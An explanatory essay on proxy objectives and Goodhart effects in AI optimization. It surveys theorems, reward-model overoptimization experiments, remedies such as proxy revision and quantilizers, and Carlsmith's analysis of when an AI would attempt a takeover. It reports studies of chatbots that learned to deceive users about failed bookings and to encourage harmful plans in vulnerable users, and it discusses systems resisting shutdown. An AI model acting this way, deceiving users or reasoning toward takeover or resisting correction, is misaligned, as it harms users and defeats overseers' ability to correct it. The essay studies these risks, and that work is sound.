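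We can build such a proxy, P, by slightly trimming the extremes of T and adding a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the worst state. Because of the trimming, this spike is the unique highest point of P. A second spike elsewhere drops to 0, so that P covers the full range. The test is less likely to detect narrower spikes, but a strong enough optimizer still ends up at the top of the first one.

This result holds for every T in the model, so it supports those who blame optimization. In a simpler model from the same paper, the values matter more. The world has a finite number of states, and people score each from 0 to 1. If they regard no state as perfect, a P that is wrong about a single state can lead every strong optimizer to choose the worst one. The paper's example is a railway junction where P is correct about three settings of the switches but gives the highest score to the fourth, in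 which two trains collide. If people are more easily satisfied and regard *n* states as perfect, and their scores take at least three different values, P must be wrong about at least *n* + 1 states to guarantee the worst outcome. It has to score all the perfect states too low, since otherwise an optimizer might choose one of them, and also score a terrible state too high.

Cross and colleagues say that the P in their continuous proof isn't particularly natural, and that they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict.

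*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a less contrived case, in which P slightly rewards something valuable only as a means. An agent can pursue a terminal goal that gives a large reward, M, but doing so commits it to a very long time in an ordinary state afterwards. P matches the true reward everywhere except at an intermediate goal, where it gives M/20. An agent that maximizes its average reward under P stays at the intermediate goal forever.

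Suppose M is 1,000 and the agent can collect it only once every 100 steps, so the terminal goal is worth 10 per step. Suppose also that the proxy wrongly gives 50 per step for waiting at the intermediate goal. This error is small compared with M, but it is five times the best average true reward the agent could get, so a guarantee that limits the loss to twice the error per step gives no protection. People can make a similar mistake with money if they come to value it a little for its own sake and never spend it.

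*Formalizing the fragility of values* conjectures that, given people's actual values, a non-trivial fraction of the approximations an AI might realistically acquire would lead to catastrophe under a plausible amount of optimization, and that another non-trivial fraction would lead to a good outcome. It does not estimate either fraction.

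## Experiments with random and with learned objectives

Researchers can estimate how often a wrong objective does harm by drawing T and P at random many times, optimizing P, and measuring the change in T. Such experiments also test Armstrong's remark, because random objectives aren't chosen to resemble what people care about. If T still falls, human values aren't needed to explain the fall.

### Random rewards in small worlds

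Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the largest experiment of this kind. They used simulated worlds in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward for each state it enters:

- grids from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 squares, where two opposite corners end the run;
- grids of up to 9 × 9 squares with a cliff along one edge, where an agent walking next to the cliff may slip;
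- networks of 2 to 512 states with random probabilities of moving between them;
- branching trees in which some of the end points stop the run and the others send the agent back to the start.

In most of these worlds, the states that end a run had rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and all other states had rewards between −1 and 0. Karwowski and colleagues drew two sets of rewards this way, changed a random share of the values to zero, and used the first set as T. They blended the two sets in ten proportions to get ten versions of P, ranging from close to T to largely unrelated to it.

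They varied the strength of optimization by giving the agent a bonus for acting randomly and gradually reducing it. As the bonus shrank, the agent went from acting almost at random to maximizing P. A second method, in which the agent picks better actions with exponentially higher probability, gave much the same results. They rescaled T so that the worst possible policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, and recorded how far T's final value was below its peak.

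T rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. When P was further from T, the falls tended to be larger and the peak came earlier. Agents that cared less about later rewards had slightly smaller falls. The number of states made no significant difference. In two follow-up experiments that varied this number, the fall averaged less than 3 percent of the distance between the worst and the best policy, including cases with no fall.

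This result fits neither side of the 2019 exchange very well. The falls appeared with random numbers, so they don't require the values Armstrong had in mind. But T kept its gains about four times in five, more often than the commenter's view suggests. The exact share doesn't mean much, because it depends on how the experimenters blended T with the other rewards and which worlds they chose.

A fall from the peak also differs from a decline as measured by T(*a*) − T(*p*). The agent began by acting almost at random, so T could drop well below its peak and still end far above its starting point. The 19.3 percent therefore includes an unknown number of cases in which stopping earlier would have been better, but T still ended higher than it began.

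### Why T turns down

In these worlds, T is a sum of rewards with no diminishing returns and no indispensable feature, so the explanations Armstrong favors can't account for the falls. Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls geometrically.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is then a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A policy's score is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so T and P each rise fastest in one direction. Most training methods roughly follow the direction in which P rises fastest. While the path stays inside the solid, T also rises if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path hits a side, it turns and follows that side in a direction that still raises P but may lower T.

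A triangular feasible set is enough to show this. Let *x* and *y* be nonnegative with *x* + *y* ≤ 10, let T = 2*x* + *y*, and start at ⟨0, 0⟩. The maximum of T is 20, at ⟨10, 0⟩.

| P | Where the path hits the limit | T there | Where it ends | T at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + 2*y* | ⟨3.3, 6.7⟩ | 13.3 | ⟨0, 10⟩ | 10 |
| 3*x* + 2*y* | ⟨6, 4⟩ | 16 | ⟨10, 0⟩ | 20 |

With the first P, T rises to 13.3 and then falls to 10. Karwowski and colleagues would count this as a fall, though the shortfall is 10 and there is no decline. With the second P, the path turns the other way at the limit, and T keeps rising to its maximum.

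T can fall along a side only if the angle between P and T is larger than the angle between P and a line perpendicular to that side. Those angles are 37 and 18 degrees in the first row of the table, and 7 and 11 degrees in the second. In larger worlds the path hits one side after another, and T may start falling at each turn. The path also meets later sides at an angle closer to perpendicular, which makes a fall more likely as optimization gets stronger.

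This is good evidence for the view that optimization causes the harm. The sides of the solid come from what the agent can do, much as the resource limit did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and the argument works for any T that adds up rewards. But Armstrong's mirrored goal also exists in this setting. For the first P in the table, 2P − T is 3*y*, which rises to 20 where the path hits the limit and then to 30. Someone with that goal gains from the same turn that lowers the first person's score by 3.3 points.

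### Random weights on a fixed list of goods

Another simulation, described in a forum post on toy models of misaligned optimization, is closer to ordinary human wants. An agent shops for a household on a fixed budget. T is the sum of *c*ᵢ log *x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the amount of good *i* and *c*ᵢ is how much the household values it. The best policy is to divide the budget in proportion to these weights, but the agent has only estimates of them, so it uses those instead.

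Suppose two goods have true weights 3 and 6, and the agent estimates them at 0.2 and 1.2. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the household would want a third of the budget spent on the first good, while the agent spends a seventh. For the household, this is as bad as losing 11 percent of the budget. But the loss grows without limit as the estimate for one good approaches zero.

The researchers then drew many households at random. Each estimate was the true weight multiplied by a random factor, and a parameter σ set how far off the estimates tended to be. For each household, they generated about a thousand random ways of spending the budget and ranked them by the agent's estimate.

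When σ was 1, a typical estimate was off by a factor of 2.7, and the average T rose steadily to the top of the agent's ranking. When σ was 3, a typical estimate was off by a factor of 20. The average T then rose only up to about the 95th percentile of the ranking and fell sharply above it, so a household would on average have been better off with the agent's fiftieth choice than with its first. The effect was stronger when there were few goods and when their true weights were similar.

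These results are averages over many households. For a single household with a single set of estimates, T rarely rises steadily with the agent's ranking, even when the errors are modest. The researchers believe the effect would disappear if the agent knew how unreliable its estimates were and allowed for that. Armstrong hoped for something similar from an AI that takes its uncertainty into account.

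This simulation uses random weights, but T is always a sum of logarithms, which makes every good indispensable. Armstrong attributes the effect to this kind of shape, and the simulation can't show whether the effect would occur without it. It does show that even with such a T, the errors in the weights must be rather large before stronger selection starts to hurt on average.

The same post describes a second simulation in which T is a random polynomial rather than a function with a human-like shape. A state of the world consists of five numbers between −1 and 1, and the polynomial is multiplied by a factor that makes T zero at the edges. A simulated person ranks 20 example states, with occasional mistakes, and the agent tries to reconstruct T from the ranking. The ranking gives the agent very little information for estimating the polynomial's 1,024 coefficients.

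The researchers ran this 100 times and compared the agent's ranking of 1,000 new states with the true one. The agent's top-ranked state was among the true top 100 in about a quarter of the runs, compared with the tenth expected by chance. It was also among the worst 200 in about a quarter of the runs, compared with the fifth expected by chance. The post concludes that in this respect the agent does worse than one that optimizes a random function. That conclusion is weak, because getting 25 such runs out of 100 instead of 20 could easily be luck. The excess of very good outcomes is much too large to be luck.

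### Over-optimizing a reward model

Chatbot developers usually train P on human judgments, so its errors aren't random draws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on optimizing such a P too far.

Seeing T fall requires measuring it repeatedly, and having people rate enough answers would have been very expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Its score, which they called the gold reward, served as T. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, and each smaller model served as a P.

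They then optimized a language model's answers for P in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and P picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimized behavior, and set T to zero at the start. The following curves fitted the results well:

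- best-of-*n*: T = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: T = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α determines how fast T rises at first, and β determines how strongly it bends down later. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The formulas also distinguish between a fall from T's peak and a decline below its starting level. Under best-of-*n*, T peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β, twice as far from the original behavior. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. Between the peak and that return, stronger optimization makes the answers worse, but they are still better than the original model's. If the curves continued forever, T would fall without limit, but the researchers advise against extrapolating them to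 systems capable of new strategies.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so T peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. When the language model that wrote the answers had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less from optimization because it started out better, but T peaked at almost the same distance.

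Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain these curves, because T would then keep rising with P. They mainly blame the extremal kind of Goodhart effect. For example, longer answers may have been better in nearly all of the training examples, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. (Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause, though Kwa and his co-authors found little sign of them.)

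Over-optimization also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgment of which answer is better used in place of T. Correcting the objective for answer length didn't remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

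### Whether better reward models remove the fall

The reward models in the 2022 experiment are small by current standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied T, and models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned P from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. A language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers used P to choose among different numbers of these answers and recorded the highest average T that any number gave.

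That peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons M, roughly as √(log M). Aouad and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose the T of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they say nothing about any others. The system can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2M, and the expected maximum of *n* normal draws grows only as √(2 log *n*). The full bound is

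gain in T ≤ *s*√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2*q*M)})

where *s* is the standard deviation of T among answers, K is the KL divergence the system may use, and *q* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. If the data are the limit and *q* is close to 1, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

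For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, and growth in proportion to log M explained 99.0 percent, a difference too small to distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to √M or M fit clearly worse. For the two larger models, √(log M) fit significantly better than all three alternatives when the labels contained no mistakes. The fit was looser when noise flipped about a third of the labels.

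The theory puts a ceiling on T but doesn't describe a fall in T. In the construction that reaches the ceiling, P is the expected value of T given the comparisons, so when a system maximizes P, the T it achieves equals P on average. This need not hold for a trained reward model. The scaling law concerns the height of the peak, so we can't infer from it whether T falls less steeply afterwards when P is based on more data.

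Together, the two experiments suggest that better reward models raise the peak and delay the fall, with steeply diminishing returns to more data. They don't show that the fall disappears. The largest P in either experiment had 4 billion parameters, so neither shows how far one can optimize against much larger reward models before the fall begins.

### Declines below the starting point

Most of these results measure the fall from a peak. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a stricter standard. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as human driving, and count P as a proxy if it correlates with T under that policy. They call the outcome reward hacking only if optimizing P causes a decline, leaving T lower than it was under the base policy.

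They tested five simulated settings. In a traffic simulator, P rewards a high average speed and T a short total commute. The system raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In a pandemic simulator, P leaves out the political drawbacks of some decisions. In a diabetes simulator, T measures the patient's health, while P gives priority to keeping the cost of insulin low. In a chatbot setting, a small reward model serves as P and a larger one as T. In the fifth setting, a robot that should water tomatoes gets extra reward under P for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there.

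The table gives the median T over five runs. The scales differ from row to row, and higher is better throughout.

| Setting | Base policy | Maximizing P | Maximizing P but staying close to the base policy | Training on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
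| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Maximizing P caused a decline in every row. In the traffic and diabetes simulators, the decline was many times larger than the most the system could have gained by training on T itself. These numbers are weak evidence of how often declines happen, because earlier researchers had used the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators as examples of reward hacking.

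When the system had to stay close to the base policy, maximizing the same P improved on that policy in every row. The table shows the best result for each setting among several kinds of restriction. For each kind, Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that gave the best T, which designers normally can't find because they can't measure T. The researchers also prove a guarantee that doesn't rely on such a choice. Measure the gains in T and P in standard deviations under the base policy, let *r* be the correlation between them there, and let χ² be a measure of how differently the new policy behaves. Then

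gain in T ≥ (1/*r*) · [gain in P − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)]

as long as the new policy does nothing the base policy would never do. For example, if *r* is 0.8 and χ² is 1, T is sure to have improved once P has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

This bound depends on how well P tracks T in familiar conditions and how far the system departs from them, not on what T rewards, as those who attribute the harm to optimization would expect. But the bound only gives conditions under which T is safe, and doesn't imply that T falls when the system goes further.

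### Optimizing for users' approval

In the experiments described so far, whatever judges the system stays fixed, so a system can exploit mistakes in P but can't influence the person who gives the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a system that can influence that person. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training, to get more approval from users. Other language models simulated the users and their thumbs up or down.

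There were four kinds of conversation:

- A user who is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, talks to the chatbot as to a therapist.
- A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails where the user can't see it.
- A user asks for advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that gives away their own opinion.

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well with few exceptions, mostly in the third kind of conversation. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage harmful plans, flatter extreme opinions and leave out the risks of dangerous choices. When a booking failed, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In terms of P and T, the users' later health and their knowledge of what had happened were unmentioned features, and the chatbot sacrificed them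 to gain approval.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded such behavior. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with a population in which only some users rewarded it, and the text about each user contained hints about whether they were easily led. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly. An average over all users could therefore look fine, or even improve, while a small group suffers serious harm. Whether T declines depends on how much weight T gives to harm to a few relative to benefits to many.

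The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and sometimes scored better. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behavior. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed its simulated users to reward harmful answers. In the advice conversations, these users had a good experience after making the harmful choice and so gave higher ratings, a setup the researchers call unrealistic. The study therefore doesn't measure how many real users would reward manipulation, but it does show that a chatbot can find and exploit such users without being told to.

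Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate P deliberately, but they expected such manipulation to matter eventually and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents involved in a security incident that July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored.

### What stands in for T

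Every experiment needs a T that a computer can calculate. In these experiments, T was a table of random numbers, a formula, a simulator's score or a larger reward model. None of these measures everything a person cares about, and it is hard to see how the T in any experiment could.

This matters most for the experiments with reward models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't capture a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. Raters may, for example, choose an answer that only looks right. Any feature the raters never thought about is missing from both the large reward model and the small one. Optimization could then drive that feature to its minimum while both scores went up, and the outcome would count as a success. Conversely, the large model may give a low score to an unusual answer that people would have been glad to get. Laidlaw and colleagues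 ran into a related problem. They didn't train a chatbot on the supposedly true reward, because they found that a system could exploit that reward too with enough optimization.

The random-reward experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters specify T exactly. They give the clearest answer to Armstrong's "only", since they show that T can fall from its peak even when no human values are involved. They don't show whether human values make such falls more common or deeper. An experiment to test that would keep the world and the error in P the same and change only the form of T, for instance from a sum to a product or a minimum. Karwowski and colleagues used sums in all 30,400 cases, and the shopping simulation used logarithms for every household.

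## Whether errors can be corrected before they do damage

In most of the models and experiments so far, designers choose P once and don't intervene while a system optimizes it. Real people would probably notice if things got worse and try to stop the system or give it a better objective. Grace thought the harm from an imperfect objective depends largely on whether they get that chance. Nobody can correct an AI that has suddenly taken over the world, but if AI systems gain influence gradually, she said, the outcome depends on how hard their errors push the world away from good futures compared with how hard people can push back.

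### Fragile under which conditions

The reviewer of Grace's post went further and argued that nobody can say whether value is fragile without specifying a starting state and what happens next. The reviewer's example was a society that already managed the effects of machine learning well when recommender systems arrived. People there would have given social media less of their attention, so mistakes in training a recommender would have harmed them less.

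People who disagree about fragility could then find out whether they disagree about which errors are dangerous for a given way of optimizing, which systems and institutions can tolerate those errors, or which systems people will build.

Wentworth preferred to study fragility separately from any particular scenario, so that people could reuse the answer. Both positions seem partly right. When *x* and *y* share 10 units and P is *x*, maximizing P destroys all of *xy* and none of *x* + *y*, no matter who is optimizing or how fast. But this is the loss at the maximum of P, and whether the world reaches that maximum depends on the system and the people around it.

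### Whether fragility gives an AI a reason to take over

In a 2024 essay on fragility and takeover, Carlsmith separates three questions:

- How good would the future be if an AI took over?
- Would an AI try to take over if it could do so very easily, in many different ways?
- Would it try if success were uncertain?

Fragility most directly affects how good the future would be after a takeover, which was Yudkowsky's original subject. A simplified version of Carlsmith's account shows how it also affects the AI's decision whether to attempt one. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and a future under human control at *h*. If its chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worthwhile for the AI when *p* is greater than *h*.

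An AI that is certain to succeed gains from taking over even if *h* is 0.99, so the argument about easy takeovers doesn't need fragility. But if *p* is 0.3, the AI will try only if *h* is below 0.3. Fragility could make *h* that low, because if small differences in values make a future worthless, the AI may have as much to fear from human control as humans have to fear from AI control. It would then accept poor odds. (Fragility need not work in both directions. An agent that cares only about preventing suffering could be fairly content with a universe of paperclips.)

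Carlsmith also considers the AI's objections to particular methods, such as violence. An AI with many routes to power could choose one that it doesn't object to, so even a very virtuous AI might take over unless it objected to ruling at all. Yudkowsky once described a possible target for alignment as an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and optimizes the galaxies without letting anyone stop it. Carlsmith points out that this would still be a takeover, though a benevolent one. Getting an AI's values right therefore doesn't ensure that people can still correct it.

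Even if fragility holds, *h* may be fairly high. An AI that mainly wants to finish its current task has little reason to mind what humans do with distant galaxies. Another AI might get 99 percent of what it wants from a small amount of resources, which people could let it have. Carlsmith suggests creating institutions that credibly promise AIs an acceptable share, but he doesn't work out how to make the promise credible.

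A takeover may also require many AIs with different values to cooperate. If each expected a tenth of the winnings, an attempt certain to succeed would be worthwhile only for AIs with *h* below 0.1.

### Many agents and respect for autonomy

Many people worry less about fragility when power is spread among many agents, even if none of those agents shares their exact values. Carlsmith has looked for an argument for this view and hasn't found one that satisfies him. Agents who can make binding agreements might merge their goals and act as one agent, or divide up the universe and each maximize their own goal in their own part.

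Whether spreading power among several agents protects people depends on whether any of them defends what the others neglect. Rivals might stop each agent from getting more than, say, 90 percent of what it wants, which would help if the damage came from the last 10 percent. The recommender system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper behaves somewhat like this, since most of its losses came at the very end. But Carlsmith replies that an agent with rivals still picks the best option available to it. Suppose a rival takes a fifth of the recommender's resources, so that the squares of its four features can add up to only 80. The recommender still drives diversity and well-being to zero, and T ends at 12.6 instead of 14.1. A rival would help if it insisted on a minimum level of well-being, which P omits.

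A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that agents might keep to their own parts of the world out of respect for each other's autonomy. Such an agent optimizes strongly within its own part and wants others to run theirs. If its other values are slightly wrong, most of the damage stays within its part. The reader wasn't sure that this respect would last as agents reflected on their values.

Carlsmith similarly argues that if an agent cares even a little about how things go by other agents' standards, this could make a large difference, provided its other wants are easy to satisfy. But the agent would have to understand those standards and not mix in its own, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail at this.

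### Holding the unmentioned features still

The simplest remedy in the formal literature is to forbid the machine from changing any feature that P omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if P equals T whenever the omitted features are at their starting levels. The machine can then reach only states where P equals T, so every gain in P is an equal gain in T.

In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at their starting levels prevents a decline in T but can leave it far below its maximum of 20. If diversity and well-being start at 6 and ad revenue and engagement at 3, the machine can raise ad revenue and engagement to 3.74 each, which raises T from 18 to 19.5. If diversity and well-being start at 1 and ad revenue and engagement at 6, T rises only from 14 to 16, because the machine can't move resources back to the neglected features.

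P must also weigh the named features correctly. Suppose the service starts with the named features at 3, as before, but P counts revenue ten times as heavily as engagement. The machine raises revenue to 5.3 and cuts engagement to 0.5. T falls slightly, to 17.8, although the machine hasn't changed diversity or well-being.

In practice, the hard part is telling a machine to preserve features that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to limit a system's effect on the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

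### Replacing the proxy at intervals

Another remedy is to change P as the world changes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps P, replaces it, or switches the machine off.

Without further assumptions, checking the machine guarantees nothing, because between two checks it could gain a little revenue while destroying an enormous amount of diversity. Someone who wants to be safe in the worst case should therefore switch it off immediately, which means gaining nothing from it.

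Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that the machine is *efficient*, which means roughly that it doesn't waste resources and that it cuts a feature not in P only to raise those in P. By their Theorem 3, if P can include only J features, it should include the J with the highest current sensitivity, meaning those where a unit of resources adds most to T. P should again agree with T when the other features stay where they are. Close enough to the current state, any efficient change that raises P also raises T, because resources move from features where they do less good to features where they do more.

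This holds only for small changes in the features, because the sensitivities change as the features do. In the recommender example, a P that includes revenue and engagement starts to do harm once all four features reach 5.

The machine must therefore not move too far between checks. If the safe region extends one unit from the current state and the machine moves at most a tenth of a unit a day, a check every ten days is enough. If a new version is a hundred times faster, people have to check every 2.4 hours and know each time which features now matter most.

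The guaranteed improvement can also stop before T reaches its maximum. Suppose P can name two features, and the four features are at 4, 4, 4 and 7.21. Three features are tied for the highest sensitivity, so there is no unique top two for Theorem 3 to apply to. Moving resources away from the fourth feature would still raise T above its current value of 19.21.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining the two remedies. P names the most and the least sensitive features, and the machine keeps all the others fixed. The next table applies this method to the four features. The machine finishes each round before P changes.

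| Round | Features named in P | Levels afterwards | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4, 4, 4, 7.21 | 19.21 |
| 1 | First and fourth | 5.83, 4, 4, 5.83 | 19.66 |
| 2 | Second and fourth | 5.83, 5, 4, 5 | 19.83 |
| 3 | First and third | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

They prove that this procedure approaches the best possible T under their assumptions. T never falls, and it can keep rising as long as two features differ in sensitivity or some resources are idle. When neither is true, the state is the best one, provided that T is concave and the cost function is convex. (Roughly, returns never increase and extra units never get cheaper.)

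Neth objects that this procedure requires people to measure every feature at some point and to know how much each contributes to T. People use proxies because they can't do these things, and anyone who could would have little need for a proxy. This is a serious objection to the claim that the procedure is guaranteed to reach the best state, but a weaker one to the general idea of revising P. Revising P requires people to know only what matters most in conditions close to the present ones, which is easier than describing T for every state a powerful optimizer might reach.

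Neth also mentions using several proxies and requiring the system to do well on all of them. This helps if different proxies cover different features, but it doesn't protect a feature that none of them measures.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth prefers a less ambitious strategy that he calls "chill optimization". People construct the best P they can, let the system optimize it, and if T starts to fall, they stop the system and try to construct a better P. They need to know only whether T is rising or falling, not what T consists of.

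This strategy has weaker guarantees. People who use it may never reach the best state, and may even end up slightly worse off than they began, because T can fall from the first step. Neth finds the strategy plausible for public policy, although officials may, for legal or institutional reasons, keep optimizing a measure they know is failing.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop optimizing without observing T. In their geometric picture, T can start to fall when the optimizer hits a limit and turns. If designers know the largest possible angle between the directions in which T and P rise fastest, they can calculate whether T might fall after the next turn and, if so, stop before that turn.

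In the earlier triangular example, where T = 2*x* + *y*, suppose the designers know only that the angle is at most 40 degrees. Under the rule, they would stop at the limit with either proxy. This saves 3.3 points of T when P is *x* + 2*y*, but gives up 4 when P is 3*x* + 2*y*, because T would have kept rising. If they knew that the angle for the second proxy was at most 10 degrees, they could safely continue. They can't get such a bound from P alone, so they need independent evidence of how close P is to T.

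### Choosing a good option instead of the best

A *quantilizer* optimizes less hard from the start. It takes an ordinary source of plans, such as the things a competent person might do, ranks the plans by P and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If an ordinary plan has probability *r* of being disastrous, the chosen plan has probability at most *r*/*q*, because disastrous plans can't make up more than *r*/*q* of the top group even if all of them are in it.

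If a learned P badly overrates one plan in a million, as in the earlier case, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing an overrated plan, whatever those plans are like.

This bound doesn't depend on the form of T, but it requires the ordinary source of plans to be safe. It also weakens with use, since a system that makes 10,000 choices a day could make one disastrous choice a day on average. Designers can get more ambitious plans by lowering *q*, but if *q* is one in a million, the bound no longer rules anything out. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to tasks that people could already do reasonably well.

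### A race between capability and better proxies

A forum post responding to a talk by Hadfield-Menell questions whether a machine can trade features against each other as freely as the theorems assume. An AI chooses actions, and one action usually changes many of the things people care about. In states that are easy to reach, those things tend to go together, so it is hard to raise some without the others. The more of them P includes, the harder it is to sacrifice the rest.

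In this model, each level of capability has a margin of error. If P is within the margin, maximizing it gives roughly what people want. The margin shrinks as AI becomes more capable, because a more capable AI can find stranger actions that separate features that used to vary together. But AIs may also get better at learning what people value, which would make P more accurate. Whether P stays within the margin depends on which happens faster.

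Suppose, for illustration, that the margin starts at 8 and halves with each new generation of AI, while the error in P starts at 2 and falls by a quarter each time. The error stays within the margin for four generations. In the fourth, the error is 0.84 and the margin is 1. In the fifth, the error is 0.63 and exceeds the margin, which is now 0.5. P has improved at every step and nothing has gone wrong before the fifth generation, so people who judged only by results would have had no warning.

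Research on limiting side effects could widen the margin, and research on learning values could reduce the error. The post doesn't predict whether the error will stay within the margin, because that depends on many facts about AI that its writer was unsure of. A commenter replied that there are fewer possible worlds in which it does, so optimists have the burden of proof. But counting possible worlds doesn't show how likely each one is, especially when developers are trying to bring about the safe ones.

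### If the system resists or the loss is hard to see

Replacing P and stopping early both require the system to cooperate. A system that maximizes its current P has a reason not to, because it will usually score lower on that P if people switch it off or give it a different objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that preserving people's ability to change P is key to their solution, but they assume people keep this ability and don't show how to preserve it.

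Neth acknowledges that AI systems may not let people switch them off. He cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks that getting systems to accept shutdown is arguably easier than constructing the best P for every state. A commenter on Grace's post hoped that an AI which understood and respected people's wish for control would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. If so, people could correct mistakes in its other values later. A mistake in its idea of permission would be more dangerous, because people might then be unable to correct the other mistakes.

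Even a cooperative system can do harm before anyone knows that T is falling. Suppose the recommender takes the route described earlier, on which T peaks when P is 10. If P rises by half a point a week and people see the effects on T four weeks late, P is 12 when they first see a drop. By then T has fallen half a point from its peak, to 19.5. If P rises by a full point a week, P is 14 and T has fallen to 16 when they first see a drop. Some real delays are far longer. The Texas study of school ratings measured pupils' earnings at age 25, about ten years after the tests.

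The shape of T also affects how much warning people get. Suppose *x* and *y* start at 5 each and the system moves units from *y* to *x*. The table assumes that people notice only when they have lost 5 percent of T.

| T | Units moved when people notice | Loss if the system stops one unit later |
|---|---|---|
| min(*x*, *y*) | 0.25 | 25% |
| *xy* | 1.1 | 18% |
| √*x* + √*y* | 3.0 | 10% |

Someone who needs both features notices the problem sooner but loses more from the same delay in correcting it, so quick correction matters more when values are fragile.

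All of this assumes that people can judge T. Neth points out that if T depends on things they can't measure, they may not be able to tell whether it is rising or falling. The system may also mislead them, as when the chatbots trained on simulated users' approval claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. And when people see T fall, the system may not be the cause. A natural disaster or a hostile group might be lowering T while the system does some good, and stopping the system would then make things worse. Comparing places that use the system with similar places that don't would help separate these causes, but nobody can make that comparison for a system that affects the whole world at once.
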